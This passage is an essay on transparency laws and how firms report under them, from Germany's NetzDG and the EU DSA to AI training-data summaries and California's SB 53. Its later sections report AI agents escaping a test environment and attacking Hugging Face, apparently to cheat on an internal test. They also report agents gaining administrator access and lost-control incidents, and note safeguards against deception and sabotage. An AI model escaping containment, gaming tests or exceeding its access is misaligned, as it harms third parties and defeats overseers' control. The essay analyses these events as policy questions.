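The gap lasted for at least two years, as figures in Peukert (2022), *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, show.

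| NetzDG complaints | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2018 | 1,704 | 214,827 | 264,818 |
| July to December 2018 | 1,048 | 250,957 | 256,462 |
| January to June 2019 | 1,050 | 304,425 | 503,464 |
| July to December 2019 | 4,274 | 277,478 | 843,527 |

Even this table mixes units. Facebook's first figure is the number of posts, not the number of reports, which was 886.

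The larger totals don't measure illegal speech either. When a complaint takes seconds to make, people also report posts they merely dislike, and Peukert notes that most observers find it plausible that users report many posts that break no law. YouTube and Twitter also checked complaints against their own rules before turning to German law, and by the first half of 2021 YouTube was removing hardly any posts on the basis of the German law alone. Software carried out more than 90 percent of moderation at both Facebook and YouTube, mostly without a complaint, so even a perfect count of complaints would have missed most of their moderation.

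### A fine for counting too little

In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, fined Facebook €2 million because its first report was incomplete. The office found the form "too hidden" and said Facebook steered users towards the ordinary tool without making clear that there were two ways to complain. A network with several channels had to explain how they differed and report complaints from all of them.

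Facebook said it had met its obligations and that parts of the law "lacked clarity", according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder. It had a point about which complaints to count, because the law did not define a complaint about unlawful content, and a user who reports a post for breaking a platform's rules has not necessarily alleged a crime. Parliament added a definition in 2021, which suggests the original wording was unclear. Under that definition, any user report counts in case of doubt, whichever channel the user chose.

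But the vague definition doesn't explain the form's location. A page several clicks away in a help section is hard to describe as "directly accessible", and YouTube and Twitter put the option beside each post. Facebook also had a reason to make the form less visible, because the 24-hour deadline and the reporting duty applied to NetzDG complaints, while complaints under a platform's own rules were largely unregulated by the law. An official evaluation that Peukert quotes concluded that the stricter the law's requirements became, the more reason platforms had to steer complaints into their own systems. Using one set of rules worldwide also costs less than maintaining a German version.

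Either account could be true even if no one at Facebook meant to deceive. A lawyer could have read "complaint" narrowly in good faith, and managers could have readily accepted that reading because it was cheap to follow. Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating transparency?*, compared Facebook's and Twitter's designs and treat the fine as an early case of a regulator acting against dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. They argue that a company influences what the public learns through the data it releases and how it collects and presents them.

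Facebook appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2021, but the company had already changed the form. In the second half of 2020 it began putting a NetzDG link beside each post, and by the first half of 2021 everyone in Germany had the link. The new form automatically filled in the link to the post and the contact details of anyone who was logged in. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021) lists 77,671 reports in six months, almost 90 times the first total. Reports from official complaints bodies rose from 113 to 13,642.

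A rise this large is good evidence that the form had caused much of the original gap, since a change in German users' behaviour could not plausibly explain it. It is weaker evidence that the fine worked, because Facebook waited about a year before it began to move the link, and by then the government had proposed to tighten the law. The old and new totals are also not directly comparable. In 2018 one report could cover several posts, and 886 reports covered 1,704 posts. The form beside a post accepted one post at a time, and several people could report the same post, so in 2021 there were more reports than posts.

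Facebook's fine was still the only one by the end of June 2020. The office had by then opened 1,462 proceedings under the law, 1,353 of them after users complained that a platform had left a post online, and about half had ended without consequences. In a statement published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the office said that 32 proceedings concerned transparency reports and 18 concerned the design of complaint channels. It had therefore noticed that reporting varied, but had fined only the most conspicuous case.

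The German government wanted the reports partly to judge whether the law worked. Heldt concluded that the first ones were unsuitable for that purpose. Parliament could not tell from them whether Facebook had less illegal speech than Twitter, dealt with it through other channels, or had made complaining harder.

### One database for every platform

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has since replaced most of the German law, leaves platforms less freedom to decide what to count. Since September 2023, the largest platforms have had to send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each decision to restrict a user's content in the EU. The Commission publishes the statements in one database. Every platform fills in the same fields, including whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's terms, what restriction it imposed, and whether it used automation.

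The totals still differ widely. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements from a two-month period and found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Automated systems detected and decided most cases overall, but X reported using no automation.

Some of that gap must be real, because a video platform that scans every upload will make more decisions than one that waits for complaints. But platforms may also fill in the same fields differently. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, checked 353 million statements by eight social media platforms against the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a large share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X, and that the database's structure did not fully suit what the platforms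 needed to report. A researcher who took X's entries literally might conclude that the company had chosen human judgement over software, when it may only have described its process differently.

Platforms can also still choose which legal ground to cite. Most statements cite the platform's own terms, not illegality. The same post may break both, and the terms are usually easier to cite because they apply in every country, while illegality requires a judgement under a particular country's law. A low count of illegal posts in the database is therefore a poor measure of how much illegal content a platform removed. The German reports had the same weakness, which a shared form could not fix.

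The Commission has since tightened the format further by adopting common templates for the platforms' separate transparency reports. Platforms had to start collecting data for these templates in July 2025. The templates should make it easier to see when a company's figures contradict each other, but they can't settle which ground a platform should choose when two apply.

### A summary that nobody can check

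Platforms can at least count their decisions, but AI developers have the vaguer duty of describing their training data, which may include billions of documents.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the summary must describe the data's sources, the number of data points, and how the developer collected and processed the data. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and whether the developer used synthetic (software-generated) data.

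The statute doesn't specify how much detail a high-level summary needs. It lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, so one company could publish a figure for each dataset while another wrote "billions" for everything. Both could truthfully say that their data include copyrighted works, but a photographer who read the two summaries wouldn't know whether her images were among them.

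Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, a mismatch between what a disclosure law is for and what it makes companies disclose. They distinguish descriptions of data from access to the data. Access can mean the whole training set, a sample of it, or a search tool that shows whether it contains a particular document. AB 2013 requires only descriptions, which can warn consumers that a model was trained on personal information, but people need at least the search tool to find out whether a company used their own information.

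Shen and colleagues also describe an enforcement gap, because outsiders can hardly check a company's description of its training data. A model may have learned from a book without reproducing a passage from it, so questioning the model can't show that the book was absent from the data. Omissions are harder to find than false entries. If a company names a dataset, a researcher can test whether the model seems to have been trained on it, but to discover an unnamed dataset, the researcher must first guess what it is. Shen and colleagues suggest that people who know a disclosure is wrong, such as data workers or companies that sold the data, may have to prompt a check.

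That makes AB 2013 more like the readability duty in the German privacy study than the disclosure duty. An official can easily see whether a company has posted a summary, but can't easily prove that the summary lacks enough detail. If firms respond to what regulators can prove, nearly all the large ones should post something, but the summaries should vary widely in detail.

Some developers object to disclosing even this much. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025 to stop the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets, compels speech, and is too vague. The secrecy and vagueness arguments are in tension. If a general description is enough, the law threatens few secrets, and if the law requires enough detail to expose them, it is less vague than xAI claims. But a company that can't tell which reading a court will adopt still faces both risks,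 while a competitor that accepts the lenient reading can comply with a page of generalities.

### Europe's template and its first five users

The EU tried to reduce this uncertainty with a form. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and in July 2025 the Commission's AI Office issued a six-page template for it. The template has sections on the developer and model, each source of data, and how the developer respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

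Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for completed summaries in January 2026, almost six months after the duty to publish them took effect. They looked first at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four labelled summaries from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary.

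They scored the five documents on 242 points, each tied to one field of the template or to the document as a whole. Each point could earn 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions counted more. The transparency score measured clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score measured whether people could find and understand the information.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
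|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open Polish project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, which hosts open models | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The four labelled summaries lost marks for different reasons. Hugging Face put information about synthetic data in the wrong field and used a web page that was hard to save. SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers for some of its sources. Bria left out its own contact details. Blankvoort and colleagues thought most of these faults easy to fix.

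Microsoft's document had bigger gaps. It left out the section on user data and answered a question about public datasets by saying that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Phi-4 came out in December 2024, and the Act gives developers until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. Microsoft may not have owed a summary, so its grade reflects how little the document discloses and doesn't show that the company broke the law.

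The scores need some caution. Blankvoort and colleagues say that each overall score is the average of the section scores, but the published section scores don't average to the overall ones. Averaging them gives SmolLM3 about 70 percent for usefulness and Bielik about 83, which reverses their order. Microsoft comes last either way. There was also no independent second rating, because one person scored each document and a colleague then checked the result. The two never disagreed.

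A developer can also score high without revealing much. Bria trained only on licensed data, which the template has few questions about, and it scored 100 percent on every section about data sources. The framework skips fields that don't apply, which is fair to Bria. But a developer that wrongly reported having no user data would also skip those questions, and outsiders couldn't easily tell.

The large developers' silence is more informative than the grades. They have far more lawyers and engineers than a Polish volunteer project, so a lack of capacity can't explain it. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, which may be true, but smaller developers had understood the same template well enough to complete it.

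The burden of reporting and the delay in enforcement explain the difference better. Developers of open models often describe their data publicly anyway, so the template adds little work or risk. For a company that keeps its data secret, the summary could help copyright holders build a case, which is one of the law's stated purposes. The AI Office was not due to begin enforcing the duty until 2 August 2026, so companies could wait without being fined. The January search therefore can't show what companies with secret data would do once penalties applied.

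The dates leave room for interpretation too. A developer has to publish at once for a new model but can wait until 2027 for an old one, and companies constantly release updated versions. SmolLM3 was developed from an earlier model that its summary doesn't describe, and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure what the law requires in that case. Two companies with similar releases could publish a year or more apart if one treats its release as an update and the other as a new model.

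### Firms that decide the law doesn't cover them

A firm can also conclude that it owes no report at all. Under the German law, a network that received no more than 100 complaints a year did not have to publish one. According to the Library of Congress, Instagram published no report for 2018 because it had received fewer than 100 complaints. If a platform's complaint form is hard to find, few people complain, and the platform may then not have to publish the report that would have shown the low number.

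The Federal Office of Justice did not know how many platforms the law covered, because the law did not require it to find out. Some services known for inciting hatred fell outside the law because they were too small or counted as messaging apps. The office did pursue Telegram, a messaging service with large public channels, and issued fines of €5.125 million in October 2022. heise online's *Wrong recipient* reported that a court in Bonn overturned the fines because the office had addressed them to the wrong company. The ruling was therefore not based on whether Telegram's reporting was adequate.

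New York City gave employers even more say over whether its law applied to them. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. But the law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight doesn't have to have the tool audited.

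In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, less than 5 percent in each case. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the missing documents. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may believe that its use falls outside the definition. Neither the students nor an applicant could tell from the website which of these was true.

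The posted audits may also overrepresent employers with good results. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The tools may really be that even-handed. But an employer with a bad audit result has a strong reason to reconsider whether the score outweighs the interview, and if it decides that the score does not, it can leave the audit unpublished.

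In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, was hardly looking for violations. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants can seldom tell that software has scored them, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Germany had also relied on complaints. In the first year of its law, the Federal Office of Justice expected 25,000 reports of posts that platforms had failed to remove, but users sent only 704.

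The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance. Since the companies and the law were the same, most of the difference must come from how thoroughly each looked and how each read the definition. The auditors' cases were only potential because a missing audit can't be called a breach until someone establishes how the employer uses the score. An official would have to ask the employer for its records to find out, because its website doesn't show this.

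## What happens when a law lets AI developers write their own safety plans?

New York City's employers can often decide whether the hiring law applies to them. The largest AI developers have less room to do that under California's SB 53, which applies based on computing power and revenue, but they write most of the safety rules that the law makes them follow. Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes him as also saying that it "does a little, not enough".

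### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the law's computing threshold, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, also exceeds the law's revenue threshold.

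| Duty | Who has it | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework | large developers | its own risk thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Publish a report with each new model | all frontier developers, but only large ones must include risk assessments | how to assess the risks |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | large developers | the schedule, if it is reasonable |
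| Report critical safety incidents | all frontier developers | at first, whether an event meets the definition |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | all frontier developers | little, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. This wording requires a description but sets no minimum standard. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the statute doesn't clearly require it to hire any.

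SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework but also lets the developer change it. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law therefore penalises a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, but the developer can remove that commitment without penalty if it explains why.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California's public records law does not cover these reports. The office will publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, so outsiders won't be able to compare developers by the incidents they report.

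Legislators softened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

SB 53 also gives no official the job of routinely checking whether developers follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California has also not settled how detailed a framework must be, which Ziosi lists among the choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice.

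New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 also rely on published safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around that approach. A company may therefore have to write one plan that satisfies several states, or a separate plan for each.

### Twelve plans on one scale

Developers published safety plans before any law required them to. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies had plans that outsiders could compare. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these plans for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons for each.

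Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Part of the plan | Median company | Best practice on every criterion | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
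| Treatment: safeguards against known risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis: measuring risks against set limits | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The table gives some indication of whether companies fall short because they can't do better or because they won't. Appointing a senior risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, and at least one company had described such a post in detail. Yet the median company scored zero for having one, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Governance is also where the median company falls furthest behind its peers. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company reaches only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development. A lack of technical capacity therefore explains weak risk analysis better than it explains weak governance.

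Fear of fines can't explain the differences, because no regulator could yet have punished a company for a weak plan. Market position may explain some of the differences. A company with less capable models may reasonably think its models pose little risk of catastrophe and write a short plan, which would score badly on criteria meant for the most dangerous systems.

Many of the plans left their most important commitments open. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying what these would be.

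Several companies judged their risks relative to those of competitors. Weibo's managers did something similar when they told censors not to be stricter than Tencent. If every developer may relax its standards when a competitor does, they can all become laxer without breaking their plans. Some companies had already weakened their commitments in later versions of their plans without clearly explaining why.

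The scores depend on the criteria, which came from an earlier proposal by co-author Siméon Campos and colleagues. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software would choose different ones. The scorers also had to use judgement, and they checked whether a plan contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good. The scores cover only what companies wrote. Cohere may take precautions that it left out of its plan, and Anthropic may fail to take some that it promised.

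All twelve plans also date from before SB 53 took effect, when a company that broke a promise risked only its reputation. Scoring the 2026 versions on the same 65 criteria would show whether companies made fewer promises once a court could enforce them. SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, though they may want to promise more to satisfy customers and employees.

### Signing Europe's code

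The EU gives developers more guidance on what a plan should contain. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, but its safety and security chapter is only for those with the most capable models.

Signing the code is voluntary. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A developer that refuses must still obey the Act and show compliance another way, so the code is close to an optional rule for meeting a compulsory standard.

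Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full code before the duties took effect in August 2025. When Google signed, it warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that its copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

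xAI's choice matches its conduct in California, where it sued to block the law on training-data summaries. The company seems to object more to describing its data than to describing its safety tests, and that would be a commercial reason for its choice as much as a matter of attitude to risk. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. It also delayed or withheld more AI models in Europe than its main competitors did, which could mean that it took European law more seriously than they did or that it wanted to change it.

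Signing the code does not seem to predict how open a company is with the public. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclosed their training data, computing power and how people used their models. IBM and Mistral both signed the whole code, but IBM scored 95 and Mistral 18. Meta scored 31 without signing, and xAI scored 14 after signing one chapter. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, although the 2025 index added new indicators and companies.

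Thirteen companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the index came out only a few months after the code. The index also measures public disclosure, which is not the code's main aim. Signatories owe much of their documentation to the AI Office and to companies that build on their models, so a developer could meet every commitment in the code and still tell the public very little. The index would therefore be a poor measure of which companies comply with the Act.

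### Two readings of one safeguard

The first public dispute under California's law came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal system for classifying risks. According to Nolan, the safeguards were for cases in which the model itself misbehaved, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

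OpenAI answered that high cyber risk did not trigger the safeguards unless the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model, although it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has a plausible rationale. A model that can write an attack but loses track of a long task has less opportunity to act on its own, so safeguards against misbehaviour may matter less. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. He suggested that OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed or updated its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

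Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model was autonomous. There was no definitive test, so OpenAI relied partly on the judgement of its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The dispute shows how an ambiguity can move from a statute into a company's own safety plan, where the company has the first say on what it means. SB 53 does not specify when a model becomes dangerous, so OpenAI chose a threshold. After the model crossed it, people disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do next. Under OpenAI's reading, the answer depended on the model's autonomy, which nobody could measure reliably.

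A sincere misreading might not have protected OpenAI if the dispute had reached court. SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading statements, but it has no such exemption for developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. Good faith could still have reduced the penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

A judge would also have had to decide how to interpret a text that the defendant wrote. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. SB 53 directs courts to interpret the law itself liberally, but it gives no rule for interpreting a developer's framework. If judges borrowed the contract rule, developers would have good reason to clarify or delete ambiguous promises. But developers could protect themselves by writing ambiguous promises if judges accepted any reasonable reading the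 developer offered.

It is also unclear when explaining a framework amounts to amending it. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification if its safety report materially changed the existing one, but not if the report only clarified what the framework had always meant. Outsiders can't easily tell which it did, because they don't know what the drafters intended.

### The risk of a clear promise

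The Midas Project's next allegation concerned a document with clearer wording, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026. It committed the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and each tier had its own safeguards.

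Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers in the safety reports for its next major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

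OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical", so it could argue that it had done equivalent work under another name. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework doesn't cover loss of control, so OpenAI couldn't make the same argument about that risk. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, in which case any breach would be in its reporting, not its testing.

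In February, OpenAI could answer its critics by reading the text differently. By September, it had promised to put each model in one of three numbered tiers, and anyone could see that its safety reports left them out. A developer that had promised only to "assess serious risks as appropriate" could have published the same reports without giving the Midas Project any omissions to count.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a developer's plan contains 30 promises that outsiders can check, and the developer has a 5 percent chance of missing each one in a given year. On average it misses 1.5 a year. If the Attorney General seeks the maximum penalty for one miss in five, the developer can expect to pay $300,000 a year. A less open developer that does exactly the same safety work but makes only three checkable promises can expect to pay $30,000.

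But the difference of $270,000 is tiny for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and even the $2.7 million difference under the original $10 million cap would have been small. Penalties alone therefore give large developers only a weak reason to write vaguely. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws, where a company's own words can be evidence against it, probably give them a stronger one.

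OpenAI's four categories are the same four that the EU's code lists for the most capable models, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, one of the four. So OpenAI seems to have written the document partly for Europe. If it is also the company's framework under SB 53, as Forlini describes it, California's Attorney General may be able to enforce commitments that OpenAI made to satisfy the EU.

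Keeping one framework for daily use and another for regulators also resembles the symbolic structures that Edelman found among American employers. The comparison would fit closely if the second document changed nothing inside OpenAI, but it would be misleading if staff did the work the document describes and reported it in the older format. An inspector could find out which happened by asking for the internal assessments, but readers can't tell from the public reports.

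### The attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's testing environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

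OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and no disclosure rule in SB 53 applied to any of them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
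- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The agents apparently injured nobody and caused less than the $1 billion in damage that would count as a catastrophe. Only the item on deception left much room for argument. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and escaping through a security flaw does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone. Pho reported that California officials concluded the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Scott Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024, and Wiener said after the attack that the governor should have chosen that bill.

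Besides its reporting duty, SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised specific controls on its tests and the company neglected them, the Attorney General could in principle have sued, even though nobody had to report the attack. Whether SB 53 covered the conduct behind the attack therefore depended partly on what OpenAI had chosen to write in its framework.

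The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The cited laws may have been more useful to Bonta because SB 53 offers only a capped penalty for breaches by developers, while the complaint also asks for a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models.

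The complaint nevertheless relies on an idea close to the one behind SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by promising secure testing environments and robust monitoring. Detailed assurances can therefore also expose a company to liability under general consumer law. The nuisance claim rests on the danger OpenAI allegedly created, not on its promises, so a developer with a vague safety plan would be just as open to it. This reduces the advantage of writing vaguely.

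OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state Attorney General's complaint alleges that the company refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with already public information. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

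Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic and Meta had also reported escapes, so the suit alone can't show that OpenAI was less careful than its competitors. But disclosing more makes a company easier to sue, so other developers may decide to volunteer less. In the paper-mill study, a fine on one mill made the others pollute less, but those mills had to report their pollution every month. AI developers can respond to enforcement against a competitor by not disclosing incidents that fall below SB 53's threshold.

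### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

On 21 August, about a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their systems better throughout development. It said its own new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

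The request may be sincere. OpenAI had just learned that a model could do damage before release and had paused some work on Astra until it could improve security. A company that has seen its own controls fail knows better than most legislators which rules are missing.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also reported a less flattering interpretation of OpenAI's request from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura said the extra staff, technology and review committees would cost smaller developers more than they could easily bear, creating a "moat" around OpenAI. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs but young companies often could not. Kimura thought the request could protect OpenAI's lead and still be good for safety.

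The strength of the moat explanation depends on which companies the new duties would cover. If the duties applied only to large frontier developers, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt, and the duties would do little to keep it out of the market. They would become a real barrier if legislators later extended them to smaller companies.

OpenAI may have been thinking about its large competitors instead. It was already paying for better security, and a legal duty would make Anthropic, Google and Meta pay for it too, much as tighter limits did with competing pulp mills in British Columbia. A company can want such a rule because it cares about safety, because it wants to stop others from undercutting it, or both. We can't tell OpenAI's motive from the request alone, but its reaction to a bill that cost it more than it cost its competitors would be a better test.

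The proposal's definition of a serious incident was also favourable to OpenAI. It covered conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not another incident in the state's complaint, in which OpenAI's agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. A developer under that definition would have to decide for itself whether an escape that stayed inside its own network was serious enough to mention in its safety plan.

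## Should a safety regulator narrow the differences, and how?

If California decided which escapes were serious enough to mention, instead of leaving that to each developer, developers' safety plans would become more alike. That would help if the plans differ because some companies misread the law or save money at other people's risk, but it would do harm if companies have found different good ways to be safe.

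### When differences are worth keeping

Strictness costs some firms less than others. In the invented example, the capable firm chose a strictness of 0.8 and the ordinary firm chose 0.4, and together they spent 2.4. If a regulator ordered both to comply at 0.6, average strictness would stay the same but total spending would rise to 2.7, because the ordinary firm would spend 1.0 more and the capable firm only 0.7 less. Where protection depends on average strictness, it is therefore cheaper to let the firm with better engineers comply more strictly.

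A compliance gap can waste money when it comes from a firm's mistake. The alarmed firm also chose 0.8, but only because it overestimated the odds of a fine. Together, it and the ordinary firm spent 4.0, but they would have spent 3.6 if both had complied at 0.6. So a regulator needs to know why two firms differ before deciding whether to narrow the gap.

Differences between firms can also show what works. None of the twelve safety plans that SaferAI scored had the best practice on every criterion. If a regulator had made all twelve companies copy the highest-scoring plan, it would have lost the better ideas in the other eleven.

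People can learn from firms' different approaches only if they can see the results. SB 53 lets developers try different safeguards, but the state will publish incidents only as an anonymised summary. Officials may be able to work out which safeguards failed, but competitors and researchers won't.

Uniform compliance can also spread mistakes. Nearly all the websites that used the privacy-policy generator eRecht24 repeated its outdated paragraph. If a regulator made every AI developer use the same test for dangerous capabilities and the test failed to detect one, every developer would miss it.

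### When the least careful firm matters most

Suppose five firms offer similar services. Four careful firms each have 24 percent of the customers and a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The fifth has 4 percent of the customers but a 10 percent chance of failure. The table shows the average customer's risk of harm, assuming the firms fail independently.

| What changes | A failure harms only that firm's customers | A failure harms everybody |
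|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| The four careful firms cut their risk to 0.1% | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| The careless firm cuts its risk to 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

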